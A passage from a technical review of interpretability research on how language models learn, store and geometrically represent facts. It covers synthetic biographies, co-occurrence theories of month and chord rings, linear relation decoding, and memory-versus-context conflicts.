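To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li read the activations at several points in a biography. Their probe combined a linear classifier with a small trainable adjustment to the vectors representing the input tokens. In the basic version, the probe predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was close to 100% for every attribute before the text had stated any of them.

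The difference comes from whether the model can predict an attribute from the ones before it, without using the name. If the employer always follows the birth date, the birth city, the university and the subject, those values together identify the person. The model can learn "born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, so Meta" and never connect Meta with the name. A question gives only the name, so the model lacks the values it learned to rely on. Shuffling the sentences removes this shortcut, because no fixed set of attributes comes before the employer. This also explains why the birth date, which always came directly after the name, was the only attribute that the basic model often got right, in 33% of cases.

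In a second test, the researchers gave the model only a name and trained probes to read all six attributes. The probes' accuracy closely followed the share of questions the model could answer after fine-tuning. The basic version also serves as a check on the probes. They had the same design in every version but failed in this one, where the model had memorised every biography, so their success elsewhere can't come only from their own ability to learn which name goes with which value.

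These results also matter for the orderly domains. Gurnee and Tegmark, among others, read activations at an entity's name. A probe that fails there shows that the model hasn't linked the attribute to the name, but the weights may still hold the fact in a form that the model can retrieve only from a particular sentence. Conversely, probes may work well on famous cities partly because many texts describe those cities in many different ways.

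Of the six attributes, only the city of work is determined by another, the employer, and the models were generally worst at answering questions about it. When a biography named the employer first, the model tended to link the city to the employer instead of the person. The team-to-sport route is therefore a real possibility, because a model that can predict one fact from another may learn that connection and neglect the fact's direct link to the person.

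BERT-style models learned similar shortcuts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained one to fill in hidden words in the biographies, and it learned to predict part of a value from the rest, such as the city "Bellevue" from the state "WA". It later did well on birth dates and subjects, whose words are largely independent, but poorly on the other attributes, even with varied text.

However, only some of the people need several biographies. The researchers added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each, and left the texts about the original people unchanged. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books had no such effect. Training on the celebrities seems to teach the model to attach attributes to names, even for people whose biographies appear in only one form.

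### Three stages of learning

*How do language models learn facts?* adapted these biographies to track learning during training. Its standard experiment used 64,000 people and a model with 44 million parameters. Every sentence contained the person's full name, the sentences were always in random order, and each attribute had 25 templates. For each person, the researchers reserved five of the 25 templates for testing, so a model couldn't make a correct prediction by recalling a sentence. They also removed the link between employer and city so that a model couldn't derive any fact from another.

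Learning went through the same stages in nearly every setting they tried:

1. The model quickly learns which values are possible and how common they are.
2. Its performance then stays level, sometimes for a long time.
3. It begins to learn facts about individual people.

During the level stretch, the loss is exactly what a model with no knowledge of individuals would have. When predicting a person's university, such a model gives each of 200 institutions a probability of 0.5%, so its loss is −ln(0.005), or about 5.3. Any lower loss means that the model has learned something about particular people. Real facts don't allow such a clean baseline, because nobody can calculate how well a model could guess an athlete's sport from the name alone.

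The length of the plateau is almost proportional to the number of people, but the model keeps changing during it. The researchers saved one model's attention patterns at various points in training, then trained a new model from scratch with those patterns in place of its own. With patterns saved after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than untrained ones, because they put too much weight on words such as "studied at" and too little on the person's name.

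The explanation is that training corrects a model by passing each error back through the connections that produced it. Until attention connects the university with the name, little of the error reaches the feed-forward steps at the name, where the model would store the fact. On this account, the extraction step that Google DeepMind traced in Pythia has to develop before the model can store much in the lookup. The patching experiment is good evidence that attention limits the speed of learning, but the researchers acknowledge that the evidence on what the attention patterns do during the plateau is only correlational.

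If the model builds a general mechanism during the plateau, practice on a few people should shorten the plateau for everyone. The model did leave the plateau sooner when some people appeared more often than others, though it then took longer to learn about the rare ones. Starting with a subset and then switching to the whole population worked even better. With 128,000 people, the model trained this way reached an accuracy of 94.9%, while a model that spent all its training on 83,000 of them would have learned only about 63% of the facts about the full set. This partly explains why celebrities helped in the earlier experiments.

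In the third stage, as soon as the model starts to learn about individual members of its invented population, it also begins to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in its training data. Its loss on these people rises above that of a model with no knowledge, though it is still less confident about them than about the people it was trained on.

When the model was later fine-tuned on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies repaired only some of the damage. The attention patterns barely changed, and a tiny network with one hidden layer and no attention, trained on 8,192 random pairs, behaved similarly. Both results suggest that the new facts overwrite associations in the feed-forward layers. Further training on people already in the model's training data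 caused no such collapse.

### Facts without language

Biographies still mix facts with English. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) reduced each of 100 facts to a pair of tokens, such as token 17 and token 84. Each pair was placed in a sequence of 50 tokens, the rest of them meaningless filler, and the model had to produce the second token of the pair after seeing the first. Ten templates determined where the pair went and how likely each filler token was to follow another.

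The researchers varied the share of templates in which each fact appeared during training, from 0.1 (one template) to 0.9 (nine), and tested the fact in the others. The model saw each fact and each template about equally often at every setting. Only the combinations of facts and templates differed, so any effect must come from the variety of contexts, not the number of repetitions.

When the templates placed the facts in different positions, a model trained on each fact in only one or two templates recalled it almost perfectly in those templates but failed badly in new ones. Neither longer training nor increasing the model from four layers to ten fixed this. When all the templates used the same positions and differed only in their filler, seeing each fact in few templates only slightly delayed learning. Similarly, shuffling the sentences in the biographies helped more than rewording them.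 In both experiments, the model failed mainly when a fact appeared in a position where it had never appeared in training.

Variety also slows learning. After about 3,000 training steps, models with an intermediate number of contexts did best, because those with the most contexts were still learning. By 16,000 steps, the models with the most contexts had caught up.

To find out which part of the model caused the failures, Behnia and colleagues copied components from a model trained on varied contexts, froze them, and trained the rest on facts that each appeared in one template. With copied attention patterns, the model learned where facts belong but still gave the wrong ones. Copying the output vectors alone didn't improve recall either, but copying them with either the attention patterns or the input vectors did. In the biography experiments, where the contexts were already varied, good attention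 was enough to remove the plateau. With too few contexts, the fault is spread over several parts of the model, which is another reason to be cautious about saying that a fact is stored in one set of weights.

### What invention buys and what it costs

The designs differ most in how often each fact appears during training. A later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), calls each appearance an exposure. For the invented facts, researchers can calculate the number of exposures from the training settings.

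| Study | Facts | Model | Exposures per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Sports of 1,500 real athletes | 2.8 billion parameters | Unknown |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, basic version | Six attributes of 100,000 people | 124 million parameters | About 540 |
| *How do language models learn facts?* | Six attributes of 64,000 people | 44 million parameters | About 32 |
| Behnia and colleagues | 100 pairs of tokens | 4 layers, activations of 32 numbers | About 19,200 |

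With invented facts, a researcher knows what the model saw in training and can separate causes that occur together in real text. A famous athlete appears more often than an obscure one, in more kinds of sentences, and next to more related facts. In invented data, the researcher can change how many kinds of sentences state a fact and keep the rest the same. The researcher also knows that the test questions weren't in the training text and that the names carry no clues to the answers.

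But experiments with invented facts are less realistic. In their first study of invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li used models of up to 682 million parameters. They later went up to 1 billion, still well below Pythia 2.8B, which was a small model even in 2023. The people in the biographies may be born on February 31 or long before the company they work for existed. More importantly, they have no friends, rivals or teammates, and their attributes are unrelated to each other. Real text is full of such relations, and a model may use them to store facts in ways that experiments on invented data can't show.

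Some checks suggest that the main result isn't due to the templates. Allen-Zhu and Li had a Llama model write freer biographies, with invented details about hobbies and careers. Adding celebrities to this data raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%. They also cite later work with similar conclusions about Llama 7B, which was trained on ordinary text.

A compromise is to insert invented facts into the training of a larger model. Fine-tuning a finished model is a poor way to do this if new facts overwrite old ones as quickly as they did in the small models. Chang and colleagues (2024) instead added fictional facts to the text during a model's main training. According to *How do language models learn facts?*, each encounter made a fact slightly more probable, and the gain faded gradually when the fact didn't come up again. The forgetting was milder than in the small models, probably because a few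 added facts change the training text much less than a whole new population does.

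## Does the order come from the model or from the text?

Writers mention January and December together more often than January and July. A program that only counted such pairs and compressed the counts might arrange the months in a circle without reasoning about the calendar. The same could be true of places, dates and animals, since words for nearby or similar things tend to appear in the same texts. If word counts explain the order that researchers find in language models, that order is weak evidence that a model has worked anything out.

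The suspicion that the order comes from the text predates large language models. Gurnee and Tegmark cite work from 2009 onwards that roughly recovered the relative positions of cities from co-occurrence statistics. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted the coordinates of cities no better than word2vec's fixed word vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that this study covered only small models and a few hundred cities, but as Barenholtz points out, they didn't try fixed word vectors on their own data.

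### How far fixed word vectors go

Barenholtz ran that test. For each place or historical figure, the baseline averages the fixed vectors of the words in the name, and the same kind of probe predicts the coordinates or year of death from that average. An average can't distinguish two places that share a name, so another baseline uses Wikipedia2Vec, which also has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. The table covers the held-out places and people that have an article vector.

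| Source of the vectors | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words of the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words of the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

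The article vectors do about as well as Llama 2 7B on years of death. On places they match Pythia's R², but their typical error is twice as large. They also have two advantages. For an ambiguous name such as Paris, the researcher picks the right article, whereas a language model has to infer which Paris is meant. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as the datasets do. Their results show how much word associations can achieve, but not that Llama 2 gets its results the same way.

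Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors lie unusually close to the names of eastern or western places, to see what information a probe might be using. Eastern names were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and western names were closer to American universities. These words indicate location only indirectly, but a single word's closeness to the place names correlated with their coordinates at up to 0.45, and a probe can combine many such words.

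Much of the information the probe uses in Llama 2 7B overlaps with these associations. Barenholtz removed the part of the model's activations that a linear map could predict from the word vectors. This removed at most a third of the variation, but R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing as much variation in random directions had almost no effect. However, both the activations and the word vectors encode a place's country, so the overlap may be mostly country information.

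### From counts to vectors

These results show that word counts contain the order, but not why it takes the shape of a ring or a curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the shapes mathematically. They count how often two words, i and j, occur within 16 words of each other, with more weight for closer pairs, and compare the result with chance:

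M = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

P(i, j) is the probability of the pair, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of the single words. M lies between −2 and 2. It is 0 for a pair that occurs as often as chance would predict, and 0.67 for a pair that occurs twice that often, which is close to the logarithm of 2 (0.69).

Earlier work had shown that word2vec comes close to factorising the matrix of these values. In other words, it looks for vectors whose dot products reproduce M as well as the number of dimensions allows. The solution uses the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that keeps its pattern when the matrix multiplies it and changes only in size. The factor by which it changes is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word:

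coordinate = (the word's entry in the eigenvector) × √|eigenvalue|

With fewer dimensions than words, the method keeps the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest.

Karkada and colleagues then assume that, in a domain such as the months, M depends only on the distance between two items. M should therefore be the same for January and March as for June and August, or for November and January.

### Four seasons by hand

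The four seasons are few enough to work through by hand. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite seasons.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiply the matrix by the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1). Winter's row gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2, and so does every other row, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.2. For the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), winter's row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, spring's gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the whole pattern comes back 0.8 times as large. There are four such patterns:

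| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 | Nothing; it is the shared mean |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 | Winter from summer |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 | Spring from autumn |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 | Winter and summer from spring and autumn |

Principal component analysis subtracts the mean, which removes the first row. The equal pair then supplies the first two components. When each pattern is scaled to length 1 and multiplied by √0.8, the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, with winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63).

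The seasons lie on a circle rather than an ellipse because the two eigenvalues are equal. They must be equal because shifting every season forward by one place turns one pattern into the other and leaves the matrix unchanged. The last pattern raises winter and summer 0.22 above the plane of the circle and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle.

The assumption about distance doesn't guarantee that the ring comes first. If opposites had the value 0.5 and neighbours 0.2, the equal pair would have eigenvalues of 0.5 and the alternating pattern 1.1. The first principal component would then only separate winter and summer from spring and autumn. The ring comes first only if neighbouring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones, which depends on the text.

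### Circles, arcs and readable coordinates

The months work in the same way. Each row of their matrix is the row above shifted by one place, so the eigenvectors are waves around the cycle. Their values at month x are cos(2πkx/12) and sin(2πkx/12), where k is the number of waves in a year. The pair with k = 1 traces the circle once over the year, and pairs with larger k add ripples to it.

In Wikipedia, M falls roughly exponentially as the gap between two months grows. For such a decay, Karkada and colleagues calculate that, in the limit of many evenly spaced items, the size of wave k is proportional to

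1 / √(1 + σ²π²k²)

where σ measures how slowly M falls, on a scale that gives the whole cycle a length of 2. The slowest waves are therefore the largest, which is why a plot of the first two components shows a plain circle and the ripples appear only in further dimensions.

A range of years has a beginning and an end, so its waves don't need to join up. The slowest wave rises from one end of the range to the other and puts the years in order. The next wave has similar values at both ends and a different one in the middle, so the years form an arc instead of a straight line. In word vectors from Wikipedia, the curve also had kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that M no longer depends only on the distance between years.

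A linear probe can recover the year by adding waves together until they approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. For many evenly spaced items, the squared error falls roughly as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components the probe uses and D is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places. This fits the earlier finding that a few components were enough to put places and dates in order, while predicting exact values took many more.

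Karkada and colleagues checked these predictions on 3.37 million Wikipedia articles, computing vectors for the 25,000 most common words directly from the eigenvectors. The months formed a ring and the years formed an arc. The researchers left out "May" when choosing the axes because it is also a verb. Gemma 2 2B produced similar shapes after prompts such as "The month of the year is January". Because the model processes numbers digit by digit, its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 also resembled one another.

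The 48 contiguous US states aren't evenly spaced, so the researchers computed the expected patterns numerically. Both the predicted and the actual patterns varied slowly across the map. In Gemma, they had to skip the strongest pattern, which mainly marked states with two-token names.

The agreement is partly due to fitting. Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the counts for months and years, and chose the two constants for the states by eye. Their predictions usually match the relative sizes of the waves but not the absolute sizes. The simple theory assumes that no eigenvalue is negative, but the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

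### Erasing the link between months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the ring comes only from sentences that name two months. They summarise the test as removing all such sentences, but the procedure they describe in detail is a change to the matrix. They set the value for every pair of months to chance, so that M was 0, and left all other values alone. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the erased values.

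Words other than the month names also carry information about the order of the months. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. If the time of year affects how often many words appear, neighboring months will occur near similar words, even if their names never appear together.

To test this, the researchers computed vectors from only the 12 months and 10 seasonal words, again with the values between months erased. The ring reappeared, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen".

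In the idealised theory, vectors with as many dimensions as there are words reproduce every value of M, including the erased ones. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the method compresses M and keeps only the strongest patterns. A seasonal pattern that runs through thousands of words is far stronger than a change to 144 of M's 625 million entries.

This result undermines the simplest form of the objection, that the ring only records which months appear side by side. It supports a broader form, because the text contains the order of the year many times over and a very simple method can extract it. But the evidence comes from word vectors, not a language model. A more direct test would be to delete whole sentences, which would also remove some of the links between months and seasonal words, and train a language model on the remaining text.

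### Why trees split from the top

Nava and Wyart apply the same theory to categories within categories. They kept a word only if it met three conditions:

1. WordNet lists it as a noun.
2. It appears in Gemma's token vocabulary.
3. It has only one meaning among the candidate words.

The main theory assumes that M falls as the number of links between two words in WordNet grows. On average it does, and the decline is roughly exponential. In the tree of organisms, each extra link multiplies M by about 0.29. Individual pairs scatter around this average, but the theory ignores that scatter.

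The numbers from the seasons show how a tree structure differs from a cycle. Suppose that, for the words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", M is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for the two plants or the two animals, and 0.2 for a plant with an animal.

| Pattern (flower, tree, bird, fish) | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.9 | Nothing; it is the shared mean |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.1 | Plants from animals |
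| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | Flower from tree |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | Bird from fish |

The broad division comes first and the finer ones follow. Nava and Wyart prove this order for trees in which every category has two subcategories and M is positive and decreases with distance. Their trees also include general words, such as "plant" and "organism", so the leading pattern varies with a word's level.

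They tested the prediction on trees of 15 words from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. For each tree, they measured how much the leading eigenvectors overlapped with the predicted ones. Vectors computed from word counts overlapped with the predictions much more than vectors with shuffled labels did. The output vectors of Gemma 2B, the model in which Park and colleagues had found right angles between categories, did too.

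Shuffling is an easy baseline to beat, because it destroys every similarity in meaning. A harder baseline would keep related words together but rearrange the levels of the tree. Testing only unambiguous words in small, regular trees also favours the theory.

Nava and Wyart then repeated Park and colleagues' test on vectors computed from the fitted exponential curve alone. The difference between a child category's vector and its parent's was nearly perpendicular to the parent's, as it had been in Gemma. Park and colleagues' definition of a category vector requires an exact right angle, whereas the co-occurrence model predicts a slight deviation even without noise, so a precise enough measurement could in principle decide between the two accounts. Gemma's angles are close to 90 degrees but not exact, which could be explained by either the co-occurrence model or errors in estimating the vectors.

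### Bach's chords and the night sky

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (October 2026) extend the analysis to domains that are not lines, grids or cycles. They consider any set of rearrangements of the words that leaves the co-occurrence values unchanged. For the months, a rearrangement moves every month forward by the same number of places. If the rearrangements can move any word to any other word's position, they determine which patterns can appear in the word vectors, and the co-occurrence counts determine the size of each pattern.

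The main new example from Storan and colleagues is music. There are 12 major and 12 minor three-note chords. Transposition moves every chord up or down by the same interval, and inversion exchanges majors and minors. Storan and colleagues counted how often each pair of chords occurs within three chords of each other in 371 Bach chorales. The table of counts has 300 independent values. Requiring the values to stay the same under transposition leaves 26, which explain 83.0% of the variation. Requiring the same under inversion as well leaves 19, which explain 82.2%. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

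The theory predicts rings on which major and minor chords interleave. On the largest ring, a major chord m semitones above C lies 150m degrees from a fixed starting angle. Chords one semitone apart are therefore nearly opposite. Chords a fifth (seven semitones) apart differ by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so they lie next to each other. Musicians call this arrangement the circle of fifths.

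Symmetry alone would also allow a ring in semitone order, but Bach's habits as a composer make the ring of fifths the largest. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

The same ring appears in ChordBERT, a small transformer for chord sequences, where its similarity to the prediction is 0.91. But Storan and colleagues calculated that prediction from ChordBERT's own activations, not from chord counts. The result therefore shows that the activations have the expected symmetry, but it doesn't show where the symmetry came from.

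Stars are a harder case for the theory. Other researchers had found that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, Storan and colleagues found no relation between how often two of these objects are named together and how close they are in the sky. They did find the relation in four observing guides, which they picked from 24 astronomy books by testing for it. Vectors from the guides had an average similarity of 0.55 to the true positions, against 0.22 for shuffled positions. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the similarity was 0.92.

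A simulation suggests that 32 to 64 times as much text, or about 4 to 8 million words, would close the gap. A model of that size could well have read that much about stargazing. But the simulation assumes that the theory is right, and Mistral might instead have learned the positions from lists of coordinates.

### Can a model use an order it inherited?

A language model learns nearly everything from text, so the fact that an arrangement came from text can't show that the model ignores it. Nava and Wyart accept that the arrangement may be useful, but argue that its usefulness isn't what produces it. GPT-2 fits their view, since it arranges weekdays and months in rings but can hardly do calendar arithmetic.

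Interventions are needed to show that a model uses a structure found in its activations. Engels and colleagues made a good start with the weekday ring. When they moved the activation for Monday to Thursday's point, the answer changed accordingly. However, the model might use the points only as seven separate labels, without using the fact that Thursday lies between Wednesday and Friday. This is more likely given Gupta and colleagues' finding that points between the days have no clear meaning.

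A better test of whether the model uses the order is to construct an item's activation from its place among the other items. Lei and Cooper did this for the elements, and Heinzerling and Inui's birth-year shifts are similar. Both results suggest that the model uses a position as a quantity, though the birth-year shifts also changed other answers.

For categories, the evidence of use is mixed, since Sakata and colleagues' swaps worked much more often in Llama than in Qwen3 14B.

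Feucht and colleagues identified some of the parts of a model that carry out a calculation. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that feed-forward step, account for most of that layer's contribution to adding two numbers. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. The neurons that matter for months and weekdays are all among these 28.

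The researchers also trained probes on addition prompts, then used the probes' directions to change the model's sum in questions about months. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and such changes generally had the predicted effect. They had to make the change ten times as strong as the natural signal, so the model may use more than these directions. Still, the co-occurrence of month names doesn't explain this decimal calculation.

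None of these interventions can show where an arrangement came from, since they would give the same results whether training had copied it from word counts or formed it because it helps to predict text. To find out, researchers have to change the training text, as Karkada and colleagues did in a simplified way for word vectors.

### What word counts leave unexplained

The theory describes words that each have one fixed vector, but in a transformer a word's activation changes with layer and context. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the bare names of the months, "May" stayed out of place on the ring through all the layers. When they put "The month of the year is" before each name, "May" moved into place over successive layers. The theory can't yet explain this correction.

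Attention may link co-occurrence counts to transformers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that attention between words, averaged over a large body of text, correlates strongly with co-occurrence. This could help explain why models that do much more than count pairs still end up with similar shapes. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) examines when an arrangement by meaning can arise without co-occurrence.

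Llama 2 7B's greater accuracy on places may come from learning richer word associations than a fixed vector can hold, or from representing location in some other way. Barenholtz notes that the comparison can't separate these possibilities.

Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse how Llama 3.1 8B turns a calendar sum such as 14 into February. The ring of months might be involved in that step, since it reappears after the addition.

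## Do findings from one domain hold in another?

Most studies of factual knowledge examine one domain with one method. When their results differ, the cause could be the facts, the model, the prompts or the measurement. For example, the Google DeepMind team traced how Pythia recalls athletes' sports, while Lei and Cooper looked for a spiral arrangement of the chemical elements in Llama, so the two studies differ in all four respects. Researchers can narrow down the cause by running one method on many relations in the same model.

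### One linear map for each relation

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez et al., 2023) examined 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Twenty-six were factual, such as the capital of a country. The others covered common sense (the colour of a fruit), grammar (the superlative of an adjective) and social bias (the gender associated with an occupation).

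They wanted to know how complicated the step from an entity to its answer is. In "Miles Davis plays the", the model starts from the activation s at the end of the name and eventually produces a final activation o, which gives "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie in between. The researchers tried to replace them all with a single linear map:

o ≈ βWs + b

A probe learns its weights from labelled answers. Here, the researchers calculated W and b from the model's own behaviour:

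1. Take eight facts that the model gets right, and write a prompt for each one with the other seven as examples.
2. For each prompt, calculate how much every number in o would change if each number in s changed slightly. This table of slopes is called the Jacobian, J.
3. Average the eight Jacobians to get W, and average o − Js to get b.
4. Apply the map to a new entity, and use the model's normal output step to turn the result into a word.

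This is like drawing tangents to a curve at eight points and averaging them into one straight line. The averaged slope was too shallow. For example, when one country was replaced with another, o changed about four times as much as W predicted. The researchers therefore multiplied W by a constant β, which they set to 2.25 for GPT-J.

They counted a match when the map and the full model gave the same first token. They also ran the map backwards. To change the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar", they calculated the change in s that should produce "guitar", made that change, and ran the rest of the model as usual.

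| Relation | Facts in the dataset | Map matches the model | Answer changes as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative of an adjective | 80 | 93% | 97% |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 84% | 94% |
| Sport of an athlete | 318 | 78% | 90% |
| Occupation of a person | 821 | 41% | 55% |

The match was above 60% for almost half of the relations. No linear method exceeded 6% for company CEOs, although GPT-J could name dozens of them.

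This difference doesn't match the division between patterned and arbitrary facts. Capitals are as arbitrary as chief executives, since knowing that Paris is the capital of France doesn't help anyone work out the capital of Poland. The map, estimated from eight other countries, can still produce "Warsaw" because it doesn't have to infer the answer. If the earlier layers have already added information about Warsaw to the activation for "Poland", the map only has to extract it. Hernandez and colleagues found that the map did much worse when applied to the name's input vector, which those layers haven't yet processed.

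The map can also give answers that weren't among its eight examples, because it uses the model's own output vectors. A classification probe can't do this, which is why the probes in RAVEL scored zero on the past tenses of new verbs.

Some of these results rest on very few facts. After the eight examples, only 16 countries remained for testing, so each counts for about 6 percentage points. The backward test also checks only the answer that should change. An edit that made Miles Davis resemble Cat Stevens in every respect would pass, but RAVEL would penalise it for changing Davis's other attributes.

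The differences between relations partly carried over to other models. The match rates in GPT-J had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those in GPT-2 XL and 0.71 with those in LLaMA 13B.

### Why capitals fit and fathers don't

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. The linear map matched the model for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. The paper suggests that a map works when the answer is something the model would readily write about the entity anyway.

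To test this, they took prompts such as "France is known for" and calculated an average Jacobian for countries, much as before. They used it to turn each country's activation into a ranking of tokens, without any information about capitals. They then looked up the rank of the answer the model gave when asked for the country's capital.

Across 28 relations, the typical position of the answer correlated with the linear map's success (rank correlation 0.74). In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. The relation itself therefore seems to matter less than what the activation already contains, though how much less depends on the model. In Qwen3 8B, applying the output step directly to the entity's activation predicted success even better, with a correlation of 0.79.

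The explanation fails in some cases. When Rohweder and colleagues let the model write freely about each entity, it mentioned the capital for only 29% of countries, yet capitals fit the linear map very well. The number of possible answers also matters. A map can often get the gender of a name right because there are only two options, even if the name isn't known for its gender. Within a single relation, the method was poor at predicting which facts would fit, with a median correlation of 0.24.

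Some of the scores are also misleading because the method checks only the first token of an answer. When asked which university a person attended, the model gave "University" as its first token for 54 of 91 people. A map can match that token without identifying the university. Names can also cause problems, as with the star "rho01 Cnc", whose strongest associations were with machining because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control.

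The researchers then used a harder set of 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. OLMo named all 22 capitals correctly, but the linear map gave only 12. High scores on ordinary lists of capitals may therefore come partly from countries whose capital is also their best-known city.

The same experiment suggests that different relations share part of the mechanism. The researchers combined the slopes from the map for largest cities with the constant b from the map for capitals. This still gave 12 capitals, while the constant alone gave none. So the slopes seem to bring out general information about the country, and the constant seems to select the kind of answer. Chughtai and colleagues similarly found that contributions from the subject and the question add up.

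### A false statement against a memorised fact

Another way to compare relations is to see how easily a prompt can override what a model has memorised. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, told models that London is the capital of Poland and then asked for Poland's capital. They tested 31 models, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on six relations. The table gives the average share of prompts that the models answered from memory.

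| Relation | Prompts | Answers from memory | Rank correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official language | 193 | 58% | 0.43 |
| Capital | 47,299 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book's author | 500 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company's headquarters | 500 | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company's founder | 203 | 7% | 0.81 |

Differences in recall can make models seem to rely on memory for languages but on the prompt for companies. When the prompt contained no false statement, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the books' authors. They seem to follow false statements about authors, but they had no memorised answer to give instead. For official languages and capitals, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters usually recalled at least 85% of the facts, so their answers reflect a real conflict between memory and prompt.

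Fouilhé and colleagues also had the models choose between the true answer and a random false one, without putting the false answer in the prompt. Every model chose correctly at least half the time on every relation, including authorship. The researchers took this as a sign of some stored knowledge, but guessing would also give 50%, so a score near 50% is not evidence of knowledge. A fairer comparison between relations would use only the facts that each model recalls without the false statement.

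Wording had an even larger effect than the choice of relation. With the same false statement about capitals, Qwen3 14B answered from memory 0% of the time when the prompt ended in a question and 95% of the time when it ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". The gap between official languages and company founders was only 51 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the largest change from wording as 80 points, but its detailed results include this 95-point change. The researchers tried the alternative wordings only on capitals, so another wording might change the order of the six relations.

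Trends in one relation can also reverse in another. Among the seven Pythia models, larger ones gave more memorised answers about capitals (rank correlation 0.82) but fewer about company headquarters (−0.56). Seven models are too few to establish either trend firmly. The effects of later training also varied between models. For book authors, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave memorised answers 60 points less often after this training, while the instruction-trained Ministral model of the same size gave them 62 points more often.

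A model that repeats a false statement may still have the true fact in its activations. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, for example that England's capital is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence. GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. When they applied the linear map for the relation to the activation at the entity's name, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time. So the rates in the table show which source determined the answer, not whether the model had stored the fact.

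### Naming the entity indirectly

Questions in ordinary writing often don't name the entity they are about. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) compares direct questions with short scenes. In one scene, a person travels to a country on business and has to fill in government forms, and the model has to say which official language they should use. The study tested nine models on 1,742 facts from nine relations, in English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

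The scenes usually lowered accuracy, most of all for capitals, company headquarters and people's native languages. Accuracy for continents hardly changed, perhaps because there are so few possible answers. Accuracy for manufacturers rose slightly in English and Chinese. Larger Llama and Gemma models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but this trend was weak in Qwen.

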